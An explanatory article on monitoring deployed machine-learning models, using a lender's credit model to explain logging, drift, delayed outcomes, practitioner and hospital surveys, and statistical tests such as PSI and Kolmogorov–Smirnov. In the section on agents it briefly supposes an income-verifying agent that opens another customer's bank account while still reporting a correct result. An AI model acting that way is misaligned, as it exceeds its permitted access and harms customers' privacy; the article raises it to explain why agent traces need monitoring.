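# What gets monitored in deployed machine-learning models: inputs, outputs, decisions, interpretability and fairness

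## What can be recorded about a model in use

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has fitted to past examples. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and payment companies use them to identify likely fraud. Model monitoring means checking a model while it is in use. The people who run the model collect data from the working system and compare them with what they expect, so that someone can step in when the two differ. Monitoring is still necessary after pre-release testing because applicants, prices and the software that supplies the model's data change after release.

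How broadly to define monitoring is partly a matter of preference. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any type of measurement after deployment as monitoring, including plain data collection. It is more useful to distinguish logging from monitoring. Logging is storing records of what a system received, produced or did, whether or not anyone looks at them. Monitoring starts when a person or a program compares those records with an expectation.

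### One loan application

An imaginary lender uses a model to score 10,000 personal loan applications a month. It approves applicants whose predicted probability of default is below 10%, which is about 6,000 of them. About a year after making a loan, the lender learns whether the borrower has defaulted.

An applicant states on a form that she earns $48,000 a year, and the lender fetches her credit file from a credit bureau. The lender can store the form and the file exactly as they arrived, with the time. If something later looks wrong, the lender can use these raw records to work out whether the bad data came from outside or arose in its own systems.

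Software then turns the raw data into features, the input variables that the model uses. Debt payments of $1,000 a month against a monthly income of $4,000 become a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25, and the date of her last late payment becomes the number of months since then. The features are worth recording separately from the raw data because the software can compute a wrong feature from a correct credit file. With both records, an engineer can redo the calculation and check whether the results match.

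The model computes a prediction from the features, here a default probability of 0.07. If the lender stores that number with the time and the model version, it can compare this month's predictions with last month's or, when a customer complains, reconstruct what happened. The lender can also store an explanation of the prediction, usually a feature attribution, which is a score for how much each feature contributed. For example, the debt ratio might have raised the estimate by two percentage points.

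Since the prediction of 0.07 is below the cutoff of 0.10, the lender's software approves the loan. This decision is separate from the prediction. A loan officer may overrule the software, and management may lower the cutoff to 0.08 when it wants to be more cautious, without changing the model. So the lender needs to record the final decision, the cutoff in force and who or what decided. Otherwise, a fall in approvals caused by a lower cutoff could be mistaken for a change in the model.

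A year later, the borrower has either kept up her payments or defaulted. That outcome is the ground truth, and the lender can compare the prediction with it if a shared identifier links the two records. One borrower is little evidence of the model's accuracy, but over thousands of loans the lender can check whether those scored at 7% default about 7% of the time.

Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, asked practitioners which aspects of their deployed models they monitored. The options, from most to least often selected, were input and output, output and decisions, interpretability output, and fairness. These cover five aspects: inputs, outputs, decisions, interpretability and fairness. The lender can record the first four for a single application, but fairness can be assessed only by comparing groups, such as the approval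 rates of women and men. To make that comparison, the lender must know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to.

### Turning a log into a monitor

Suppose 2% of applications normally arrive with no income figure. The lender wants to know if that share jumps, perhaps because someone has broken the online form. The normal 2% is the baseline, against which the lender compares the current share. The lender must also choose a time window over which to compute the current share, and a threshold, say 3%, above which the share needs attention. An alert is the message sent when the share crosses the threshold.

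A longer window reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. A day brings about 330 applications, so 2% is six or seven of them, and chance alone will move the daily share between roughly 0.5% and 3.5%. A daily check with a 3% threshold would raise a false alarm about once a week. Over a month's 10,000 applications, chance moves the share only between about 1.7% and 2.3%, so false alarms would be very rare, but a broken form could go unnoticed for weeks.

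Whoever monitors a model also has to choose a baseline. A December figure can look alarming compared with November's but ordinary compared with the previous December's. There is no general recipe for these settings. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on named baselines, and thresholds for deviating from them, among the gaps in current practice.

### Failure without an error

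Operators of ordinary software watch for crashes, slow responses and error codes. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, that a machine-learning system can pass all these checks while its answers get worse. The code can't distinguish a good probability from a bad one, because 0.07 is a valid output in either case.

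Something similar happened at Equifax, a US credit bureau that supplies lenders with credit scores. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, after Equifax changed its code on 17 March 2022, certain scoring models used features calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one. The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax concluded that over 600,000 consumers had received scores at least 10 points too low, and the CFPB found that thousands of people may have got worse credit terms as a result. Equifax settled without admitting or denying the findings.

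For a lender buying the scores, the fault was outside its own code, and a check for missing or impossible values would not have found it. Comparing that week's scores with a baseline had a better chance of exposing the fault, but only if it affected enough of the lender's applicants to shift the overall distribution.

### What can drift

Faulty code is one source of silent failure. Another is a change in the world, which the literature discusses under the name of drift. Write $X$ for the features and $Y$ for the outcome. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) splits their joint probability at time $t$ into two factors:

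$$P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\times P_t(Y\mid X)$$

The factor $P_t(X)$ describes what sort of applicants turn up. The factor $P_t(Y\mid X)$ describes how often applicants with given features default.

Data drift is a change in $P(X)$. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines it as $P_t(X)\neq P_u(X)$ for two times $t$ and $u$, and gives the example of a business whose customer demographics change. For the lender, an advertising campaign at universities might raise the share of applicants under 25 from 10% to 25%.

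Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of the model's outputs. For example, the share of applicants whom the model puts above the 10% cutoff might rise from 40% to 50%. The cause could be the students, a faulty feature or a new version of the model. The lender can see the shift without waiting for outcomes, but as Naveed and colleagues note, the shift alone doesn't show that the predictions have become less accurate. If the new applicants really are riskier, more of them should be above the cutoff.

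Concept drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. *Learning under Concept Drift* applies the term to a change in either factor, but Naveed and colleagues use it only for a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The narrower usage is clearer because the two changes call for different evidence. Suppose 1,000 of the loans a lender approves each month have a predicted default risk of 7%, so the lender expects 70 of them to default. Then rents rise steeply. The application form does not ask about rent, and new applicants report the same incomes and debts as earlier ones, but 110 of the 1,000 now default.

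No check on inputs or predictions can catch this last case, because the model computes its prediction from $X$ alone. If the distribution of $X$ and the model both stay the same, so does the distribution of predictions, whatever happens to $Y$. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this by injecting artificial drift into a fraud data set of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of indicators that needed no outcomes detected the data drift in every monitoring window, but missed concept drift whenever the features did not change. The indicators might well miss data drift milder than the kind Solozobov injected, and they would miss concept drift that leaves the features unchanged on any data set.

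### Waiting for ground truth

The lender can only tell whether its model is still accurate from outcomes, which take a year. By the time it can check January's predictions, it has handled another 120,000 applications. Solozobov calls the interval between a decision and its outcome the blind period. In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report charges they did not make, while in clinical prediction it can last years.

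*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) examines how delayed outcomes affect monitoring by simulating a mental-health classifier that gradually deteriorates. An alarm was set to go off when the model's precision, the share of flagged cases that really were positive, fell more than 5% below its baseline. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off shortly after the decline began. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health, it never went off during the simulated period. This result is partly built into the setup, since an alarm that needs outcomes must wait for them. But checks on the inputs did not make up for the delay. They found no real shift in the most predictive features, and their few alerts began before the drift did and were unrelated to its size.

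Some outcomes never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes four situations, according to whether outcomes arrive immediately or late and for all cases or only some. The lender is in the worst of these, with late and partial outcomes, because an applicant it declines has no loan to default on. Corrective action can also prevent the outcome that would have confirmed a prediction. If the lender phones a struggling borrower and agrees to an easier schedule, the predicted default may not happen, and the model will look wrong even though its prediction was useful.

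Teams therefore use substitutes for accuracy. The lender could watch for missed first payments, which show up within weeks and probably predict later defaults, though it would have to check how reliably they do so using older loans. It could also study the model's predictions. *Learning to Match* (2018) describes a model that predicts, while a customer is still shopping, whether they will write a review after their stay. Because the answer was weeks away, the team looked at a histogram of the model's outputs, reasoning that an ideal classifier would produce one peak near 0 and another near 1. They acknowledged that this heuristic cannot prove or disprove that a model is good. It would be even weaker for loans, since default is hard to predict and even an excellent credit model will give most people a middling-to-low probability.

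A more ambitious substitute is to estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities. For the 1,000 loans scored at 7%, the lender expects 70 defaults. The estimate is sound as long as about 7% of such loans do default, but Solozobov objects that concept drift breaks this correspondence, typically leaving the estimate too optimistic. After the rise in rents, the estimate would still be 70 defaults when 110 borrowers were going to default.

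### From a definition to a response

Computing a number is a small part of monitoring. Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring techniques into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The missing income figures can illustrate these stages.

The lender's team *defines* the monitor by choosing the metric, baseline and threshold. To *observe* is to collect the evidence, in this case by having software count the blank fields as applications come in. Observing involves no judgement about whether a count of 400 blanks is good or bad. The *detect* stage makes that judgement by comparing the count with the baseline. At the *notify* stage, an alert or a dashboard shows a person the finding. Someone then has to *analyse* it. An engineer might discover that all the blanks come from the mobile app, which has been dropping the field since Tuesday's update. The lender *responds*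 by repairing the app and sending the affected applications to a loan officer. Naveed and colleagues count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or starts a change, so an alert that nobody acts on does not qualify.

In the reviewed sources, software does most of the detecting and all of the alerting. It is still mostly people who choose what to measure and find out what went wrong, so a lender can buy a monitoring tool and still lack most of what makes monitoring effective.

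### When the model writes or acts

If the lender adds a language model that drafts replies to applicants, its output is a paragraph of text, and there may never be an outcome to score it against. A person or an LLM judge (a language model set to grade another model's output) has to judge whether the reply is correct and relevant. The lender also cannot assume that one good answer will be followed by another, since Rao and colleagues stress that such systems may respond differently to the same input.

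An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps and uses software tools. Monitoring one requires recording still more than its final answers. The useful record is the trace, the ordered list of steps, model calls and tool calls in one run. Naveed and colleagues warn that a satisfactory final answer can hide pointless loops, invalid tool calls or an unsafe action. Suppose the lender uses an agent to verify incomes by fetching bank statements. The agent might report the right income after opening another customer's account, and a log of its final answers would not show this.

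## What surveys say teams monitor

The list of five aspects comes from a survey that Zimelewicz and colleagues ran between January and April 2022. They sent a link to professionals at their partner companies and posted it on social media. Of the 276 people who responded, 188 from 25 countries completed the whole questionnaire, and the team analysed only their answers. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) describes the same survey in more detail. Data scientists were the largest group of respondents, and banking and healthcare were among the most common sectors.

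The question about aspects covered all the deployed projects a respondent had worked on. Respondents could tick several answers, and 153 of them answered.

| Aspect | Share who ticked it | Published 95% interval | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 62.7% | 62.4–62.9% | 55–70% |
| Output and decisions | 62.1% | 61.8–62.3% | 54–70% |
| Interpretability output | 28.0% | 27.8–28.3% | 21–35% |
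| Fairness | 13.0% | 12.8–13.1% | 8–18% |
| Others | 5.9% | 5.8–6.0% | 2–10% |

Respondents also reported what percentage of deployed projects had their models monitored at all. Of the 160 people who answered, 33% put it below 20%, 21% put it between 20% and 40%, and 19% put it between 80% and 100%. The average answer was 38.7%.

That average is based on people's estimates about projects, although Kalinowski and colleagues present it as the share of models in production that teams monitor. Someone who has seen two projects counts as much as someone who has seen twenty, and nobody checked the estimates against records. The average still suggests that a large share of the models these people had deployed were not monitored.

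### Why the published intervals are too narrow

The published intervals are about half a percentage point wide, implausibly narrow for a survey of 153 people. The cause is how the team used bootstrapping, a method for estimating how much a result might vary from one sample to another. A computer draws 153 answers at random from the 153 real ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the share who ticked a box. It does this 1,000 times. The spread of those 1,000 shares is a reasonable estimate of the survey's uncertainty. The team instead published the uncertainty in the average of those shares, which is far smaller.

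The ordinary intervals in the table's last column appear in neither paper, but they are easy to calculate. For a share $p$ among $n$ people, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.627\times 0.373}{153}}\approx 0.039$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For inputs and outputs, that is 7.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 55% to 70%. For fairness, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 8% to 18%.

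The same formula reproduces the published figures. The average of 1,000 resamples has a standard error $\sqrt{1000}$ times smaller than that of a single resample, or about 0.00124. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.24 percentage points, the published margin for inputs and outputs. With a million resamples, the margin would be less than a hundredth of a point, but the team would have learned nothing more about practitioners.

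The longer paper gives a figure of 62.4% for outputs and decisions, which is outside the shorter paper's interval of 61.8% to 62.3%. Both papers describe the same survey, and new random draws or a small difference in data cleaning could explain the discrepancy.

Some of the ranking still holds with the wider intervals. The shares correspond to roughly 96 people who ticked inputs and outputs, 95 who ticked outputs and decisions, 43 who ticked interpretability and 20 who ticked fairness. The order of the first two depends on a single respondent, but the other gaps are much harder to attribute to chance.

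### What the questions leave open

A wider interval accounts only for chance, not for ambiguity in the answer options. "Input and output" and "output and decisions" both include outputs, so the share of respondents who monitored outputs could be anywhere from about 63%, if the same people ticked both, to nearly everyone, if they were largely different people. There is also no figure for decisions alone, and someone who monitored the model's predictions but never recorded what the business did with them could reasonably have ticked "output and decisions".

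The published answers also include no category for people who monitored nothing, who may have been among the 35 of 188 respondents who skipped the question. If all 35 monitored nothing, the share monitoring inputs and outputs would fall from 63% to 51%, and the share monitoring fairness from 13% to 11%. That is the extreme case, since some people presumably skipped the question for other reasons.

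A respondent could tick a box because of one project out of many, so the 13% for fairness may overstate the share of models that had fairness monitoring. It could also understate how common fairness monitoring was among models that make decisions about people, because the respondents' sectors included oil and logistics, where a model might predict when a pump will fail and there may be no groups of people to compare. The published shares pool all the sectors, so they can't be used to check this or to find out what banks in particular were doing.

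Most respondents were in Europe and South America, largely because the researchers had contacts there. Kalinowski and colleagues acknowledge that they could not draw a random sample, but point out that the respondents' backgrounds resemble those of machine-learning teams in an earlier study at Microsoft. This is some evidence that the respondents are typical in experience and job title, but little evidence of whether people at a university's partner companies monitor their models more or less than others do.

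The survey closed in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. About three-quarters of respondents worked on classification, and a similar share on regression, which means predicting a number. The five-aspect list therefore mainly covers predictive models. It has no category for the quality of generated text or for an agent's actions.

### A later survey of practitioners

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). They recruited 63 through social media and direct messages on LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. More than three-quarters of all respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States.

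In this group, 77% said they monitored their production systems. That total includes the 47% of all respondents who used automated monitoring, 19% who monitored manually, 2% who combined methods and 9% who relied on feedback from users. Waiting for complaints is a weak form of monitoring, and without it the total is 68%.

The 77% is the share of people who monitor, while the 38.7% from 2022 is an average share of projects, so the difference doesn't show that monitoring doubled. Someone who monitors one project in five counts as a full "yes" in the later survey but contributes only 20% to the earlier average. In the 2022 survey, about two-thirds of respondents said that at least 20% of deployed projects were monitored, and some of those who answered "less than 20%" must also have come across monitoring, so 77% is roughly what one would expect if nothing had changed.

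In the later survey, about three-quarters of those who monitored their models had run into problems in production, compared with about half of those who didn't. Monitoring may reveal problems that would otherwise go unnoticed, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong. The group that didn't monitor had only about 20 people, so the difference is weak evidence for either explanation.

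Naveed and colleagues also asked which aspects practitioners prioritised. Model performance received 12%, response time 11%, safety 9%, fairness and bias 8%, and explainability 4%. The percentages for the full list add up to about 100%, so they must be shares of all the ticks, not of respondents. The 8% for fairness would mean that 64% of respondents chose it if they ticked eight aspects on average, or 32% if they ticked four. The percentages can be compared with one another, but not with the 13% from 2022.

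On that basis, fairness was a moderately high priority, with two-thirds as many ticks as model performance. But only a small portion of participants reported actually monitoring it, and Naveed and colleagues found that fairness was monitored far less often than performance, drift or response times.

The question format may explain some of this gap. Ticking "fairness" on a list is easy, and many people would feel awkward leaving it blank. The details of practice seem to have come mostly from open questions, where people write what comes to mind and may leave out things they do. Still, the low level of reported fairness monitoring matches the 2022 survey, and the question format seems unlikely to explain all of it. A single survey also cannot show whether awareness of responsible AI is growing, although the researchers take the priorities as a sign that it is.

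### US hospitals

Much larger surveys exist for American hospitals. The American Hospital Association sends an annual information technology questionnaire to hospital chief executives, who usually pass it to whoever knows the subject best. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for the federal government's health-technology office in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded, and the team weighted the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that did and did not respond.

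Of these hospitals, 71% used predictive models connected to their electronic health records, for example to estimate which inpatients were likely to deteriorate. The survey asked those hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated on their own data for accuracy and for bias. In 2024 it also asked about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring".

| Type of evaluation | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 |
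|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| After implementation | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% |

The 79% is the figure closest to monitoring, but a hospital with ten models could qualify by checking only one. It could also qualify with a single evaluation shortly after launch, because the question covers either evaluation or monitoring. The figures for accuracy and bias don't specify when the check took place, so a test before launch would count. The 58% that checked all or most of their models after implementation is a better guide to how thorough hospitals were, though it still includes one-off checks.

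Another 18% didn't know whether anyone had evaluated or monitored the models after implementation, which leaves about 3% who said nobody had. For bias, 21% didn't know. The chief information officer typically completed the form, so these answers may reflect gaps in record-keeping as much as gaps in monitoring.

Two lower figures are often quoted from a study in *Health Affairs*, which found that 61% of hospitals had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. The study used responses from 2,425 hospitals to the 2023 edition of the same survey, according to the University of Minnesota, where its lead author works. For that year, Chang and colleagues found that 80% had evaluated at least a few models for accuracy and 73% for bias, so the gap between the study's figures and the 82% and 74% for 2024 is not evidence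 of a large improvement.

The *Health Affairs* figures almost match the shares of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models in 2023, which were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. The study probably used that stricter standard, and small differences in handling missing answers could explain the remaining gap. If so, the 2024 figures to compare them with are 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Local testing doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of figures, since the question specified the hospital's own data in both years.

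The improvement was mostly among hospitals that were already checking some of their models and began to check more. It was also uneven. Among hospitals belonging to a larger system, the share evaluating all or most models for bias rose from 46% to 62%. Among independent hospitals, that share barely changed, from 30% to 31%, and the share evaluating all or most models for accuracy fell from 44% to 41%.

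Even the stricter 57% for bias is more than four times the 13% of practitioners who reported fairness monitoring in 2022. Hospitals may be more careful, since nearly all of their models concern people, but the hospital question is also easier to satisfy. A hospital's answer covers everyone who works there, whereas practitioners report only on their own projects. Any evaluation counts, and the question's example of bias is a difference in false alarms between patients of different races or with different medical conditions. Comparing patients with and without diabetes would therefore qualify, although this might have nothing to do with discrimination against a protected group.

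*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. The paper covers adoption, suppliers and uses, but not monitoring, and the 2024 figures on evaluation concern predictive models. Neither source shows whether hospitals check the notes this software drafts.

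### What papers and tools cover

Literature reviews cover what researchers study and what companies offer, which may be quite different from what people say they do in surveys. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies, of which 100 are formal publications, such as conference and journal papers, and 36 are "gray" literature, which includes preprints, blogs and tool documentation. It excludes work on monitoring large language models.

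Data drift was prominent in both groups, at 18% of the monitored aspects in the formal literature and 26% in the gray literature. Like the figures for practitioners' priorities, these seem to be shares of all mentions. The review's tables list more than 40 of the 100 formal studies under techniques for detecting data drift, so 18% cannot be the share of studies. Model performance was also among the most common aspects. Fairness received the most attention within what the review calls responsible machine learning, while interpretability was less common. Only one paper monitored business value, meaning whether the system benefited its owner.

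A year later, much the same team published the 94-source review that gave the six stages of monitoring mentioned earlier. This time, Naveed and colleagues included only approaches that practitioners had developed or used, or that came with evidence of real deployment. They also covered generative AI, which features in 50 of the sources. Their ranking of monitored properties starts with operational performance (speed, errors, cost and the health of the computers involved), data drift, safety and prediction drift. Data quality and predictive performance also get substantial attention. Business impact, fairness and changes in feature attributions rank lower, and concept drift is last, with two sources.

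Concept drift's last place is odd, because the 2025 review lists 17 studies under techniques for detecting it. The two reviews probably use different categories. The earlier one counted tracking a model's error rate as a way of detecting concept drift, while the later one has a separate category for predictive performance. A team that compares its predictions with outcomes each month could belong in either, so the low ranking doesn't mean that hardly anyone checks for concept drift.

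The two reviews also use the term "safety" differently. In the earlier one, much of the safety work concerned machines that act in the physical world, the subject of 26% of the formal studies. In the later one, safety covers harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour, and most of the sources on it are gray literature about generative AI. It ranks high there partly because many vendors now sell filters for language models.

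Reviews and surveys broadly agree that fairness and explanations get less attention than data and predictions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because 39 of the 94 sources in the later review are tool websites. A website may show that a product can compare approval rates for men and women, but not that any customer has turned the feature on. Reviews can also miss monitoring that nobody has written about. For example, a bank analyst who checks a spreadsheet of defaults every quarter is monitoring a model, but is unlikely to publish a paper about it.

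The five-aspect list from 2022 leaves out operational performance, which is among the most common properties in the later review. It came up in 2022 only because a few respondents wrote under "Others" that they logged processor and memory use. Many more may have done so without thinking of it as monitoring an aspect of the *model*.

The 2026 review also looked at how much of a system each source covers. It divides a production system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the computing infrastructure, and the application or business process that uses the output. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Most of the attention went to the model, followed by data preparation.

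Only agents have an agent layer, so a source about models like the lender's credit model could score at most four. Even four was rare, and five of the eight sources that reached it describe commercial products. The lender could therefore have thorough monitors for missing income figures and for the model's default probabilities, but nothing that connects either one to the loans it approved.

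## Data quality and drift in the inputs

Input checks need only the records the model already receives, so the lender can run them within minutes instead of waiting a year for defaults. Software first checks that the records are well formed, then compares the live data with the training data. It makes sense to ask whether the mix of applicants has drifted only after these checks.

### Checking records against a schema

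A schema describes what valid data look like. The lender's schema might require income to be a number between 0 and $5 million, allow at most 3% of applications to lack it, and limit housing status to "owner", "tenant" or "other". Text in the income field would break the type rule, an income of −$200 would break the range rule, and "lodger" would be a category absent from the training data.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source tool from Google. The tool drafts a schema from past data and an engineer corrects it, which is far less work than writing rules for hundreds of features by hand. When a new batch breaks a rule, the engineer has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. For example, an unexpected value such as "Lodger" could be a bug or an option recently added to the website.

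Many of the faults are mundane. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial service that analyses a model's inputs in hourly batches. Its examples include lengths switching from feet to inches, weights switching from kilograms to grams, and a batch with the wrong number of columns because another team's software changed how it encodes a category.

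A range rule catches a change of units only if the new values are implausible. It would reject a person's weight of 70,000, recorded in grams instead of kilograms. But if the lender's income field switched from yearly to monthly figures, $48,000 would become $4,000, which is a possible yearly income for someone who works a few hours a week. The fault would show up only in the distribution, where nearly all incomes would suddenly be low.

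Data checks also raise alerts about things that don't matter. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested a new method at a large technology company. On average, the share of the new method's alerts that pointed to a real problem was 2.1 times as high as with an earlier method, but we can't tell from this ratio alone how many of its alerts were still false.

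### Comparing training and serving data

The software that prepares training data often differs from the software that prepares live, or "serving", data. The lender's analysts might calculate the debt-to-income ratio in a monthly database job, while the website's programmers rewrite the calculation to run in milliseconds. If one version treats a missing debt as zero and the other treats it as unknown, the feature has a different meaning in live use than it had in training. Engineers call this mismatch training-serving skew.

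TensorFlow Data Validation can look for skew by matching records of the same case in the training and serving data and comparing their features one by one. Since the applicant and the moment are the same, any difference is a fault. The tool can also compare the overall distributions, which is easier when the records have no shared identifier.

Zinkevich and colleagues report a fault of this kind in Google Play, the app store for Android phones, where a model recommends apps on the home page. Using the tool, the team found that a few features were always present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs. They removed the skew and compared the old and corrected versions in an experiment on live users. The correction raised the install rate from the main page by 2%. The live comparison is good evidence that this fault had been reducing installs, though the tool's makers had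 every reason to pick a success story.

A drift test that compared this week's serving data with last week's would have missed it, because the features were missing in both weeks.

### The population stability index

Even when the data are correct, the applicants may have changed. Banks commonly measure this with the population stability index (PSI). The lender first divides applicants into income bands. With $b_i$ as the baseline share in band $i$ and $c_i$ as the current share,

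$$PSI=\sum_i (c_i-b_i)\ln\left(\frac{c_i}{b_i}\right)$$

Suppose each of four bands held 25% of applicants in the baseline period, and the current shares are 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

| Income band | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
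| Highest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |

The products add up to about 0.13. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel out a fall in another. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the PSI is infinite if a band is empty in one period but not the other. The lender would then have to merge bands or adjust the zero, and either choice affects the result.

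By convention, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher suggests that the model may need rebuilding. The lender's 0.13 therefore calls for investigation. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these cut-offs to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. They call the cut-offs arbitrary because they ignore the number of records and don't correspond to any defined size of shift. Yurdakul (2018) had already objected, in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, that people use the benchmarks without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

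Chance alone makes the PSI positive, and the effect is larger when there are fewer records. If the population hasn't changed, the average PSI for $n$ current records in $B$ bands is roughly $(B-1)/n$. With 10 bands and 50 records, that is 0.18, well into the range for investigation. Potgieter and colleagues simulated those settings and found that the index signalled a rebuild 24% of the time although nothing had changed. For the lender's 10,000 applications in four bands, the chance average is only 0.0003, so chance cannot explain a PSI of 0.13.

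They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.10. With 10 bands, the index signalled a rebuild 55% of the time at 50 records and 0.03% of the time at 500. They treat the second figure as a failure to detect change, which seems harsh because a true value of 0.10 is only just high enough to justify an investigation. The more troubling problem is that the same shift can lead to opposite verdicts depending on how many people applied.

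Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census data set with 14 features. Every day's records came from the baseline data, so every alarm was false. With a PSI cut-off of 0.2, the alarm went off on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150, on fewer than two at 200, and never at 300 or more. The lender's 330 daily applications would be just enough to avoid these false alarms, but too few if it monitored each branch separately.

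A better approach is to decide in advance how much change is tolerable. Potgieter and colleagues propose a statistic that tests whether any band's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, such as five percentage points, and allows for the sample size. TensorFlow Data Validation similarly measures drift in a categorical feature by the largest change in any category's share. Choosing the threshold is still a judgement, but a credit manager can discuss a five-point change more sensibly than a PSI of 0.25.

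### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a numerical feature without dividing it into bands. For every income $x$, it takes the share of applicants who earn $x$ or less, written $F(x)$, and finds the largest gap between the two periods:

$$D=\max_x\left|F_{current}(x)-F_{baseline}(x)\right|$$

In the income example, 25% of baseline applicants earned no more than the upper limit of the lowest band, compared with 40% of current applicants, a gap of 0.15. The shares at the upper limit of the second band are 50% and 65%, also a gap of 0.15, and at the third they are 75% and 85%, a gap of 0.10. So $D$ is at least 0.15, and could be larger if the gap is wider somewhere inside a band.

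The test raises an alarm if $D$ is larger than chance would plausibly produce. With two samples of $n$ records each, the critical distance at the 5% level is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This is 0.019 for 10,000 records and 0.0019 for a million.

With a million records in each sample, the test would therefore raise an alarm if the share of applicants earning under $40,000 rose from 30.0% to 30.2%. That is a real change in the population, but it is too small to matter, and real populations usually change by at least that much from one month to the next. A company with a lot of data can avoid most of these alarms by setting a minimum for $D$, say 0.05, in addition to the significance test.

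### Many features, seasons and combinations

Now suppose the lender tests 20 features every month at the 5% level. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that each feature must pass a threshold of 0.25%. This makes real drift harder to detect. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the features from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if nothing had changed). The threshold is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the second, 0.75% for the third, and so on. The procedure flags every feature up to and including the last one whose p-value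 is below its threshold.

If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and all the others were above 0.05, Bonferroni would flag one feature and Benjamini–Hochberg three. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms, but keeps their expected share of the flagged features at 5% or less if the tests are independent. Neither correction helps with the real but trivial differences that large samples expose.

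Singh's detailed results don't support the conclusion that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms. The KS test produced fewer than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size, and the figures were identical before and after the correction. Without a correction, fourteen independent tests should have produced a false alarm on about half the days, so the software probably applied the correction in both cases.

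Seasonal patterns also cause unwanted alarms, for example when people with Christmas debts apply every January. Using the previous January as the baseline avoids this if that month was normal. The lender could also compare each month with the one before, but it might miss a gradual change. Suppose each of four income bands starts with 25% of applicants, and one percentage point of applicants moves from the highest band to the lowest each month. The month-to-month PSI stays at around 0.001. After 15 months, the shares from lowest band to highest are 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%, and the PSI against the original baseline is 0.21.

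Some shifts don't appear in any single feature. In this example, half the applicants have high incomes and half want large loans, both before and after the change:

| Applicants | Baseline | Current |
|---|---|---|
| High income, large loan | 40% | 25% |
| High income, small loan | 10% | 25% |
| Low income, large loan | 10% | 25% |
| Low income, small loan | 40% | 25% |

The share of people with low incomes who want large loans has more than doubled, but separate tests of income and loan size would not detect the change. The lender can catch it by also monitoring the ratio of loan size to income. If the lender doesn't know which combination to watch, it can use a test that compares whole records, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD turns each record into a long list of numbers that reflect combinations of features, then compares the averages of those lists between the two periods.

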